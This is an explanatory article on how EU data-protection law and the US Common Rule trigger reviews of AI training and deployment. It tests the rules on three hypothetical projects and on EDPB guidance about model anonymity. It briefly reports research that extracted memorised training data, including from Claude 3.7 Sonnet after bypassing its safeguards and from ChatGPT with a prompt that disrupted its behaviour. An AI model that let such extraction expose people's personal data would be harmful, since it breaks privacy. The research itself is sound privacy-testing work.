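# Personal data as a trigger for reviewing AI training and deployment

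## What a personal-data trigger is and which review it starts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on information about people. Since May 2018 it has applied to anyone who handles personal data, including companies, public bodies and charities. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The GDPR applies to an AI model in the same way as to payroll software. Developers train most large AI models on text that other people wrote, and much of that text is about people, so the GDPR covers a great deal of AI work, although its drafters finished it in 2016, years before today's kind of chatbot became popular.

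The law requires an organisation whose use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk to assess that risk in writing before it starts. This assessment is usually called a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA. *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)*, from the French regulator CNIL, uses the older name for the same thing. An AI project in Europe can therefore need this review before any training begins, and people who worry about larger dangers than privacy have reason to ask how useful it is to them.

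### Trigger and content

A review trigger is a fact about a project that obliges someone to assess it before it goes ahead. The content of the review is whatever the assessors then examine, which can easily be something other than the trigger. Suppose a town requires a fire inspection for any hall with more than 200 seats. The seat count starts the inspection, but the inspector checks exits and alarms. The town chose the seat count because it is easy to check and roughly correlates with the danger. Under this rule, a workshop with ten chairs isn't inspected even if it is full of solvents.

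Personal data is a trigger of this sort. Legislators chose it because the harms they had in mind, such as surveillance, leaks and unfair automated decisions, all involve information about people. They did not have frontier risk in mind, which is severe harm from the capabilities or behaviour of a frontier model, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The standard examples of misuse are help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Severe harm from a frontier model need not involve anyone's personal data at any stage.

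A personal-data trigger can fail to address frontier risk in two ways. It may not apply to a dangerous project, or it may start a review in which nobody considers the danger. Fixing one failure doesn't fix the other. A government could require an impact assessment for every frontier model, but it would gain little if assessors still wrote only about privacy notices and retention periods. Using a much broader questionnaire wouldn't help with a project whose developer never has to fill it in.

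### Who carries the duties

Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with data, including collecting, storing, sorting and deleting it. A company that decides to train a model on scraped web pages is a controller for that training. The cloud firm that rents out the chips and follows the company's instructions is normally a "processor", which has fewer duties.

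Each EU member state has at least one supervisory authority, an independent data protection regulator that can investigate organisations, fine them and prohibit data processing. Italy's is the Garante and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). A company active across Europe deals mainly with its lead authority, the one in the country of its main EU establishment. Many large American technology firms have that establishment in Dublin, so the DPC has an outsized role in decisions about AI. A firm with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and any national regulator may open a case against it.

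The national authorities agree on common interpretations of the law through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Any of them can ask the Board for an opinion on a matter of general application, which the Board must adopt within eight weeks, or fourteen if the subject is complex. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the main European guidance on personal data in AI models, was requested by the Irish authority, which reported that its counterparts had no common position.

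### Three thresholds

The word "trigger" suggests a single switch. The GDPR has three thresholds in a row, and each imposes a different duty.

The first trigger is the presence of personal data. The GDPR applies when a project processes personal data and the controller is established in the EU, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behaviour there. The controller then needs a legal basis for the processing, and must tell people about it and respect their rights, such as the right to object. Processing personal data does not by itself require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). For example, a bakery that keeps a list of birthday-cake orders does not need one.

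The second threshold is likely high risk. Article 35(1) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) requires the controller to carry out the impact assessment before processing if a type of processing, "in particular using new technologies", is likely to put "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" at high risk. The reference to new technologies makes an AI project a natural candidate but does not settle whether it needs an assessment, and regulators have published criteria for deciding. The article also refers to "natural persons", while elsewhere the law uses the narrower term "data subjects" for the people whose data the controller processes, so the wording leaves at least some room to count harm to others.

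The third threshold is high risk that remains after safeguards. The controller must then consult the supervisory authority before starting, a step known as prior consultation. *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, the United Kingdom's version of these articles, imposes this duty in Article 36(1) where the assessment shows that the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" by the controller to reduce it. Read literally, that would send almost every impact assessment to the regulator, since a controller only writes one when high risk is likely. Recital 84, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, supports the narrower reading that regulators follow, under which the controller consults when it cannot reduce the risk by reasonable means, given the available technology and the cost. If the authority thinks the project would break the law, in particular because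 the controller has not identified or reduced the risk well enough, it gives written advice and can go as far as banning the project.

An outsider is certain to see the project in advance only at the third threshold. Before that, the controller decides for itself whether it holds personal data, whether the risk is likely to be high and whether its safeguards are good enough. If it judges the safeguards sufficient, it can keep the assessment in its own files unless an authority asks for it. The assessment still matters, because an authority that investigates later can punish the controller for a missing or careless one.

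These rules may change, because the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR. Member governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the European Parliament is due to adopt its position in February 2027, and talks between the institutions can start only after that. The GDPR amendments are therefore not yet law, but the package's separate changes to deadlines in the EU's AI Act have been in force since July 2026 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

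### Three invented projects

Three hypothetical projects serve as test cases from here on. Each developer is established in the EU, so the GDPR's territorial reach is not in dispute.

**Case A** is a public chatbot. A company scrapes a large part of the open web, trains a general-purpose language model on the text and offers the model to anyone with a browser. The text includes news stories, staff pages, biographies and forum posts, many of which include people's names.

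**Case B** is a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. A company takes a model originally trained on web text and trains it further on code and mathematics generated by other programs. The new material contains nothing about any living person. Only the company's staff use the finished model.

In **Case C**, a hospital trains a small classifier on 40,000 patient records to sort new patients into a few medical categories. The classifier can do nothing else.

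The hospital case involves personal data most plainly, and the vulnerability finder least plainly. The order is close to the reverse for frontier risk. A program that sorts patients won't help anyone break into a power grid, however badly it fails, but a model that is good at finding exploitable flaws might if it leaked or an employee misused it. Case A ranks fairly high on both, at least if the chatbot runs on a frontier model.

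### The American rule for research on people

The United States also uses information about people as a trigger for review. Its closest equivalent to the European rules is the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects, which federal agencies first published in 1991 and revised heavily in 2017. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) connects that revision with a shift in health research from direct contact with patients towards analysis of stored data.

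The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* gives the rule's current wording, as of 4 June 2026. It defines a "human subject" as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction, or "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information". The second condition is the personal-data trigger, and a researcher can meet it without interacting with anyone, for example by opening a file that contains such information.

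The review that follows is stricter than the European one in an important respect, because an institutional review board (IRB) conducts it instead of the researcher. An IRB is an ethics committee of at least five people, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve the project, demand changes or refuse it.

The American trigger, "identifiable private information", is much narrower, however, because both "private" and "identifiable" restrict it. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect no observation or recording, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it to stay unpublished, as with the rule's own example of a medical record. The GDPR has no such condition, so a politician's published voting record is personal data. Under the American rule, information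 is identifiable if the researcher holding it knows or can "readily" ascertain whose it is. The European test considers all the means of identification that the controller *or another person* is reasonably likely to use. A file can easily be identifiable under the GDPR but not under the American rule, because the researcher has no idea who the people are but a determined stranger with a second database could work it out.

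The Congressional Research Service explains that under the Common Rule, a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not count as readily identifiable, so research on it falls outside the rule. Critics object that AI and other new techniques make it easier to link such sequences to names. The rule's 2017 revision partly anticipated this objection by requiring the agencies that apply the rule to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years.

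### One web corpus under two laws

The scraped text in Case A might include a post on an open forum in which a woman, under her own name, describes her son's epilepsy. Under the GDPR, this is clearly personal data about two identifiable people, and it gets extra protection because it is health data. When the company's crawler copies the page, the company processes personal data and crosses the first threshold. The GDPR still applies even though the post is public. Public availability does affect some of the later analysis, because the EDPB counts it among the factors relevant to what people could reasonably expect to happen to their data.

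If the company were in California, the Common Rule would usually not give an ethics board authority over the same corpus. The rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and training a chatbot with investors' money usually doesn't qualify. A university project with a federal grant would meet that condition, but posts on an open forum would hardly fit the rule's definition of private information, because their authors could not expect them to stay unpublished. Even if a board decided that some posts were private, perhaps because they had leaked from a closed group, the project might be exempt under section 46.104(d)(4). That section exempts secondary research, meaning research that reuses existing information, if the information is "publicly available", or if the researcher records it in a way that conceals who the subjects are, does not contact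 them and does not try to re-identify them.

One can dispute whether the public-data exemption should cover web crawls. Under the older rule, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, said the phrase was meant for sources such as census data, according to an archived page, *FAQs from Applicants*. A crawl of much of the internet is very different from a census table. *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information*, guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), asks researchers to get in touch if merging public datasets might make individuals easier to identify, and a web corpus merges a huge number of them. These are reasons for a conscientious researcher to contact the ethics office, but they give the board no authority over a private company. Under the current text, most web-scraping projects would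 escape full review even at a university.

The hospital in Case C might also fall outside the Common Rule, even though a medical record is the rule's own example of private information. American hospitals are generally subject to the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal law on health records. The Common Rule exempts research use of identifiable records that HIPAA already regulates, to spare researchers double regulation. The hospital would still need authorisation under HIPAA from each of the 40,000 patients, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. If the hospital removed identifiers from the records first, the research might not involve human subjects at all, as the Common Rule defines them. The Congressional Research Service leaves lawmakers the question of whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers reuse their identifiable information to develop AI.

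For now, the federal government is leaning toward exempting more research from review. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule that would widen the exemptions for some low-risk research. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from the APLU, an association of public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and board oversight as being at the proposal stage.

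Case B's new training data contains nothing for an ethics board to review, but a small change to the project would start a review. Suppose a university with a federal grant recruits sixty volunteers and measures how much faster they find software flaws with the model's help. This study meets the trigger because the researchers are interacting with living people and collecting information about them, so a board must approve the work unless one of the exemptions for harmless behavioural studies applies. The board would consider consent, confidentiality and any risk to the volunteers, but not what could happen if the model proves very good at helping people find flaws. Under section 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they are responsible for.

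## Deciding whether training or the trained model involves personal data

Personal data can enter an AI project through the training data, which may describe people, and through the trained model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers that may itself contain personal data. Either can involve personal data without the other. A hospital might train on thousands of patient files and produce a model from which nobody could recover information about any patient. A company that has never handled personal records might download another developer's model and find that it can output someone's phone number.

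### What goes into training

Most text about people meets the definition of personal data, whether or not it is true or important. Information about the dead, companies as such and fictional characters does not. The GDPR sets no minimum quantity, so a developer who wants to stay outside its scope has to show that the training data contains no personal data, which is much harder than showing that it contains little.

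Scraped web text almost certainly contains personal data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation, lists public registers, news outlets, social media, forums and blogs as typical targets, and the Board considers many such sites likely to contain personal data. The draft also covers companies that obtain a corpus someone else has scraped, so a company can't avoid its scope by having another firm run the crawler.

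Chatbot conversations are a second large source of personal data. People tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marriages, and deleting the account name often leaves enough detail to work out who wrote the conversation. Users also write about their bosses, children and former spouses, who never agreed to have their information used.

Developers also license data, for instance from newspaper publishers. A licence deals with copyright, but the people in the articles are just as identifiable in a licensed archive as in a scraped one.

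Synthetic data, which a program or another model generates, is more promising. A script that generates algebra exercises produces no information about anyone. A language model that writes customer complaints will mostly invent the customers, but it may reproduce details of a real customer from its own training data. The risk is greater when a company fits a generator to real records to produce realistic fake ones, because some of the fakes may be near-copies of real people's records. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB recommends that developers consider synthetic data before they collect anything, and that they replace real data with it afterwards where feasible.

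In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model a task, scores the attempt and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Many tasks are mathematics or programming exercises that a computer can mark, and these needn't mention anyone. Personal data can still get in. Public code often includes its authors' names and email addresses, a simulated office task may use somebody's real inbox, and an agent that browses the live web will fetch pages about people. If human raters score the answers, the developer also holds records about the raters. Even so, synthetic data and machine-marked tasks are the inputs most likely to fall outside the GDPR, and they suit the skills that the company in Case B wants.

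### Whose ability to identify people counts

Data can make a person identifiable without naming them. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a means of identification is "reasonably likely to be used" depends on objective factors such as cost, time, available technology and any extra information the controller or another person could obtain. A forum post signed "marlowe77" is personal data if the writer mentions being the only vet on a small island, because any reader could find the vet's name within minutes.

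The harder cases involve pseudonymised data, in which the controller has replaced names with codes and keeps the key separately. The controller can still identify everyone. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the coded file is also personal data for a recipient who doesn't have the key, given that someone else could decode it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in September 2025 in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*. After the resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It invited their comments, replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had no key to the codes. Several people complained that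 nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them. A lower court annulled that decision in 2023, and the CJEU set the lower court's judgment aside.

The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* explains that its status depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, which lawyers call the "relative" approach. The SRB still had to tell people about recipients when it collected their comments, because it held the key and could identify them itself, even if Deloitte could not. The Court also held that a personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it, which matters for any corpus containing forum posts. The case arose under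 the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines "personal data" and "pseudonymisation" identically, so the reasoning also applies there.

Suppose the hospital in Case C sends its 40,000 records to a software firm, with codes in place of names, and keeps the key. The records remain personal data for the hospital, but they might not be for the firm if they contain so little detail that nobody there could reasonably work out who a patient is. A record with a rare disease, a postcode and a date of birth probably has enough detail to identify the patient.

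The relative approach does very little to take web text outside the definition of personal data. Even if a developer strips the username from every forum post, anyone who pastes a sentence from a post into a search engine may find the original page, username included.

### The proposed Article 25a

The Commission wanted the Digital Omnibus to write a relative test into the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member governments had opposed this since February 2026 and that a joint opinion of the EDPB and the EDPS supported their position. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

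The governments' position of October 2026 leaves the definition unchanged and adds an article on pseudonymisation, Article 25a, which appears to be the same provision as Article 29a in earlier drafts. According to a working paper from the Council of the EU, the provision has two main parts. It moves parts of recitals 26 and 28, including the test of reasonably likely means, into the binding text of the regulation, and it instructs the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation and anonymisation, with criteria for deciding when coding prevents outsiders from identifying people. In June 2026 the Council presidency before Ireland's added a paragraph on another problem. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that a recipient may pass coded data on to a third party that has the means to identify people.

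The October text keeps the wording of the definition of personal data, but the Court reads that definition as relative, and the new article supports this reading. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a relative definition, while White reports that the existing definition stays. Both descriptions are fair. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* describes the definition as only ostensibly unchanged and the pseudonymisation rules as a way to make AI training easier.

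The article would probably change very little for a chatbot trained on web pages, since the names are in the text. It could matter a good deal to firms that train on coded medical, banking or customer records. How much would depend largely on criteria that the EDPB would write after the law passes.

### An audit of a scraped dataset

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom count the personal data in it. An exception is DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from the web archive of the non-profit Common Crawl. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited a sample of about 0.1% of the dataset and found credit card and passport numbers. Scaling up from this sample, they estimated that the full dataset has at least 136,000 images of résumés.

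That is about one résumé in every 94,000 images. Under the GDPR, each person whose résumé is included has the same rights as if the dataset contained only that résumé, even though an engineer would normally treat such a low rate as negligible.

The curators wrote in their documentation that the dataset was highly likely to contain sensitive data, and they ran a program to detect faces so that the download script could blur them. The program found about nine in ten faces in their tests, but the dataset has billions of images, and Hong and colleagues estimated that the blurring misses at least 100 million real human faces. Anyone who downloads the dataset can also turn the blurring off.

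CommonPool's curators publish a table of web addresses and captions with a script that fetches the images. Every developer who uses the dataset therefore scrapes the web again and, in law, collects personal data on their own account. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times when the audit appeared. The curators intended CommonPool for academic research, but the licence on the table allows commercial use.

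People can in principle ask to be removed from such a dataset, if they know they are in it. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset with substantial overlap, and asked for the records to be removed. A LAION author answered that the website hosting the images was responsible.

These counts are for captioned images and can't be applied to the text corpus in Case A. But Common Crawl also supplies text for many language models, and there is no obvious reason why a crawl that collected images of passports would not also collect addresses.

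### The Hamburg view and the Board's

So a web-scale training set contains personal data. Whether the finished model does is a separate question, on which European regulators disagreed in 2024.

In July of that year, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which argued that large language models store no personal data. Before training, the developer splits text into tokens, often fragments of words, so a name like "Mia Müller" may become four pieces. Training adjusts numerical weights that capture how tokens tend to follow one another. The authority argued that neither the tokens nor the weights single anyone out, unlike IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers, which the Court has said can be personal data. It accepted that researchers had extracted training data from models, but doubted that attacks requiring so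 much effort count as means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone.

On this view, a company that only stores a language model on its servers is not processing personal data, and people cannot demand to be erased from the model. The authority still requires training on personal data, and any output about a real person, to comply with the GDPR.

The argument about tokens is flawed because it would also imply that a compressed phone book contains no personal data. No single byte of the file names anyone, but software can recover the names. The EDPB takes essentially this position in Opinion 28/2024. It says that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters in a recoverable form. The Board therefore refused to treat all models trained on personal data as anonymous, and told authorities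 to decide case by case.

Hamburg's argument about effort is better, and the Board's approach allows for it. A model can be anonymous if extracting personal data from it takes unreasonable effort. But Hamburg reached this conclusion for language models as a class, whereas the Board expects the controller to demonstrate it for each model.

### The two-part anonymity test

The Opinion applies only to models trained on personal data. Some of these can never be anonymous, because their purpose is to give out information about people in the training data. The EDPB gives the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it.

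For every other model, the Board sets two conditions. The likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. The test of reasonably likely means applies here too, and it covers people who were never supposed to have access.

Both conditions apply "for any data subject", so a model is not anonymous if it can output one person's address, even if it has retained nothing about ten million others. The term "insignificant" comes from the Court's case law, in particular *Breyer* (2016), which concerned whether a website operator could identify visitors from their changing IP addresses. The Court considered the risk of identification insignificant where identifying someone would be illegal, or practically impossible because of the time,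 cost and labour involved.

An older European test asks whether anyone can single a person out in a dataset, link records about them or infer facts about them. If not, the data may be anonymous. Models usually leave some room for inference, so the EDPB expects nearly all of them to need a thorough evaluation. Its list of evidence for authorities to look for is long:

- how the developer chose sources, and whether it excluded inappropriate ones and filtered out irrelevant personal data before training
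- whether it used training methods that reduce memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record can affect the model much
- whether output filters or similar measures make personal data less likely to appear in answers
- audits and code reviews to confirm that engineers built what the design described
- tests against known attacks, with details of who ran them, when, how and with what results
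- any impact assessment, or the reasons for deciding against one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer

No item on the list is conclusive. Output filters may not stop someone who has a copy of the model and can inspect it directly, so they mainly help with the second condition. A model that resists every well-known attack may still be vulnerable to others. Even if a model is anonymous, an authority that can't confirm this from the developer's records may conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability principle.

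### Lighter testing for internal models

Under paragraph 46 of the Opinion, an authority may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, because the test depends on which means are reasonably likely to be used. Strangers in unknown numbers will try an unknown range of attacks on a public chatbot, whereas an internal model has known users whom the company can train and dismiss, and whose activity it can log. Fewer attacks are plausible on the internal model, so the EDPB allows authorities to consider "different levels of testing and resistance to attacks".

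Paragraph 46 permits lighter testing of internal models, but the company must still document its reasoning and consider unintended disclosure of the model, including theft. Employees may also be better able than the public to extract data, since some can read the weights directly. Lighter testing is appropriate for an internal model that twelve people use through a logged interface, but probably not for one that four hundred engineers can copy to their laptops. Paragraph 46 is about the privacy of people in the training data, so lighter testing under it is not evidence of how dangerous a model's capabilities are.

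### What extraction experiments have found

Several research groups have tried to extract training data from language models. The first widely known experiment was by Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated 600,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-2, used statistical measures to pick 1,800 that were likely to be memorised, and checked these against the training data with OpenAI's help. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages, of which 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the memorised passages appeared in only one training document, so a model can memorise text that isn't repeated across documents, although repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

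The extra training that turns a raw text predictor like GPT-2 into a polite assistant can hide memorised text without removing it. Nasr and colleagues showed this with ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). ChatGPT seldom repeated its training data in normal use, but they found a type of prompt that disrupted its usual behaviour and made it do so about 150 times as often. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified by matching them against a vast collection of public web text. About 17% of the outputs they tested for personal information contained memorised examples of it. The extraction cost around $200 in fees, which is hard to describe as unreasonable effort. OpenAI has since blocked that method.

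More recent work has concentrated on books because of copyright litigation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues measured how likely a model is to continue a passage word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce a 50-token excerpt at least half the time. Most models had memorised far less of most books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial systems with safeguards. They recovered almost 96% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without having to bypass theirs. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after about 4%.

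A famous novel is an extreme case because the web contains many copies and quotations of it. The closest equivalent in personal data is a celebrity's biography. Someone whose name appears on one school website is at far lower risk, though the GPT-2 result means the risk isn't zero. The book experiments are still evidence against the claim that models retain only general patterns of language. They also suggest that a developer can't treat commercial safeguards as evidence of anonymity without testing them.

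Google's VaultGemma (2025) is the most interesting evidence in the other direction. Google trained this one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start, and testers who prompted it with openings from its training documents detected no memorisation. Google estimated that it was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, which is a large sacrifice for a company that wants a frontier model. The mathematical guarantee also applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than to people, so it is weaker for someone who is discussed in many documents.

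### A one-in-a-million chance, a billion times

Even a very low rate of disclosure can produce many disclosures. Suppose that a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing personal data from its training set each time someone sends a query. Over a billion queries, the expected number of disclosures is

0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000.

An internal model with the same flaw would reveal much less. Forty engineers who each send a hundred queries a day would send a million in a working year of 250 days. The expected number of disclosures would be one, with about a 63% chance of at least one. This is a reasonable argument for paragraph 46, though a 63% chance is hard to call insignificant.

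The EDPB applies its test to each person, so the total number of disclosures doesn't settle the legal question. If the thousand disclosures are spread evenly over ten million people, each person faces a risk of about one in 10,000, which a company could try to call insignificant. If they all concern the same fifty people, each can expect twenty disclosures. Memorisation is very uneven, so the real pattern is probably closer to the second. The calculation also assumes ordinary queries, and someone deliberately looking for personal data can extract far more of it than the average user, as the ChatGPT experiment showed. The Opinion gives no numerical limit and no period over which to count, so a developer who reports only a rate per query leaves out most of what an authority needs to know.

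### Applying the step to the three cases

The chatbot company in **Case A** processes personal data when it scrapes the web, even if the resulting model is anonymous. Whether the scraping is lawful depends on the legal basis. The model probably isn't anonymous, because it has learned from a large part of the web, anyone can query it, and many users will ask it about real people and expect correct answers. Users will also type personal data into the chatbot every day, so the GDPR would apply to its deployment regardless of what the weights contain.

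Training in **Case C** also clearly involves personal data, because the hospital trains on patient records and holds the key to any codes it uses. Its model is much easier to defend as anonymous than the chatbot, because a classifier that can only return one of a few categories can't output a patient's file. The hospital would still have to test for membership inference, an attack in which someone works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If everyone in the data had been treated for the same illness, membership alone would reveal a diagnosis. Some simple classifiers also store the training records and compare each new patient with them, so the model itself contains personal data. The hospital processes personal data again every time it classifies a new patient, whichever type of model it chooses.

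In **Case B**, the company built its vulnerability finder from a model that someone else had trained on web text. If that base model is not anonymous, the company has personal data on its servers from the day it downloads the weights. Further training on code might make the memorised text harder to extract, but the company can't assume that it has erased any of it. If the company had instead trained the vulnerability finder from scratch on its machine-generated code and mathematics alone, the training would not involve personal data and the Opinion would not apply to the model.

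Under Hamburg's view, the company could ignore all this if the tool's output never mentions real people, but the EDPB's view requires evidence about the base model. The EDPB wants authorities to look for documentation that the original developer gave to whoever deploys the model, covering the measures against identification and the remaining risks. If the developer supplied none, the company would have to run extraction tests itself, on a model whose training data it has probably never seen. Lighter testing is defensible for internal use, but a vulnerability finder is also an attractive target for theft, and a thief would have the weights. It is safer to assume that the model contains personal data. Many companies will reach the same conclusion sooner, once they notice that their usage logs record which employee asked what.

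## Deciding whether an impact assessment is required and carrying it out

Once a project involves personal data, the next decision is whether it needs an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. In Case A, the assessment would have to come before the crawl, even if the company's engineers think other people become involved only at launch.

Under the EU's 1995 data protection law, organisations had to notify a regulator of most processing, and regulators checked the riskier kinds in advance. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, explains that the GDPR replaced notification with self-assessment in 2018. The controller now decides whether an impact assessment is required. A controller that skips a compulsory assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum is €60 million.

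### Situations that always require an assessment

Article 35(3) makes an assessment compulsory for three kinds of processing:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a bank's scoring of loan applicants
- large-scale use of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and biometric data that identifies someone
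- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place, for instance with street cameras

The hospital in Case C trains on health data. The regulation gives no number for "large scale", but regulators look at how many people the data describes, how much data there is, how long the processing lasts and how wide an area it covers. It would be hard to call 40,000 patient records small scale, so the hospital needs an assessment even if no other reason for one applies.

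The chatbot company in Case A could hold a lot of health data even if its corpus is mostly recipes, match reports and product manuals. If it scrapes two billion pages and one in a thousand mentions somebody's health, it has two million pages of health data. The Court of Justice ruled in July 2023, as the EDPB recalls in Opinion 28/2024, that where an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set if it contains a single sensitive item, unless an exception applies. The ruling is about the ban and not about Article 35, so it doesn't prove that the company needs an assessment, but it makes it harder to argue that the health data is too incidental to count.

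Case B fits none of the three descriptions.

Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that requires an assessment, and may publish another of processing that doesn't. A company that operates in several countries therefore has to check several lists. The early drafts differed enough that in September 2018 the EDPB issued 22 opinions on them, asking some authorities to add entries and others to remove them. The British list, which Rijo cites, has a heading for "invisible processing", such as the trade in contact lists and online tracking by third parties. Web scraping is similar because the people concerned usually don't know it is happening.

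The EU's Digital Services Act can also lead to an impact assessment. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to manage "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content. If a provider identifies such risks, an impact assessment is likely to be mandatory, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). This could matter to the company in Case A if it built its chatbot into a large social network.

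### Nine criteria for everything else

For processing outside the listed situations, the standard guidance is WP248. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, published it in October 2017, and the EDPB endorsed it on the Board's first day in 2018. WP248 sets out nine criteria. Processing that meets two of them will need an assessment in most cases, and meeting only one can be enough.

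The table applies the criteria to the three cases. "Arguable" means that the answer depends on details a real company would know.

| Criterion | Case A: public chatbot | Case B: vulnerability finder | Case C: patient classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating or scoring people | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | No | No | Arguable |
| Systematic monitoring | Arguable | Arguable | No |
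| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Large scale | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Matching or combining datasets | Yes | No | No |
| Vulnerable people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Innovative technology | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Keeping people from a right, service or contract | No | No | No |
| **Clear matches** | **5** | **2** | **4** |

Case A would need an assessment even if the company won its argument about health data. The company's corpus combines a huge number of sources and contains text about people who count as vulnerable, including children and the boy with epilepsy in the forum post.

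In Case C, whether the classifier makes automated decisions depends on how staff use its output. It probably does if the category alone determines who sees a specialist this month, but probably doesn't if a nurse reads the category and then decides for herself. Hospitals have used simple statistical classifiers for decades, so the technology is not especially novel, though this classifier may be new to this hospital.

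Case B clearly matches two of the nine criteria. The first is vulnerable data subjects, because the tool's logs record which employee asked what, and employees can't easily refuse what their employer does with their data. The second is innovative technology. The arguable matches depend mostly on how much text about people survives in the base model, which the company probably doesn't know. None of the criteria covers what the tool can do to other people's computers, so making it ten times better at finding exploitable flaws would not change its score. If the company trained the tool from scratch on machine-generated data and kept no records of individual users, Article 35 would not apply.

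A count of two doesn't necessarily mean Case B needs an assessment, because the rule covers only "most cases". The company could reasonably argue that many firms keep security logs on a small team of engineers, and that few people would call this a high risk to anyone's rights. A careful company would probably write a short assessment anyway, since it takes little work and wrongly skipping it risks a fine. A company that decides against one should at least write down why.

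Opinion 28/2024 gives little help with this decision. In paragraph 17, the EDPB lists impact assessments among the topics that the Opinion does not analyse, along with sensitive data and automated decisions. It says only that the assessments are an important part of accountability where high risk is likely. Yet in paragraph 58, the evidence of anonymity that it wants authorities to look for includes any decision that no assessment was necessary. A developer must therefore be ready to defend a decision that the Opinion doesn't explain how to make. Paragraph 56 says that the duty to document processing covers the training of a model even if the aim is to produce an anonymous one, so the hospital can't skip its assessment on the ground that nobody will be able to extract a patient's data from the finished classifier.

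### A common template but no common list

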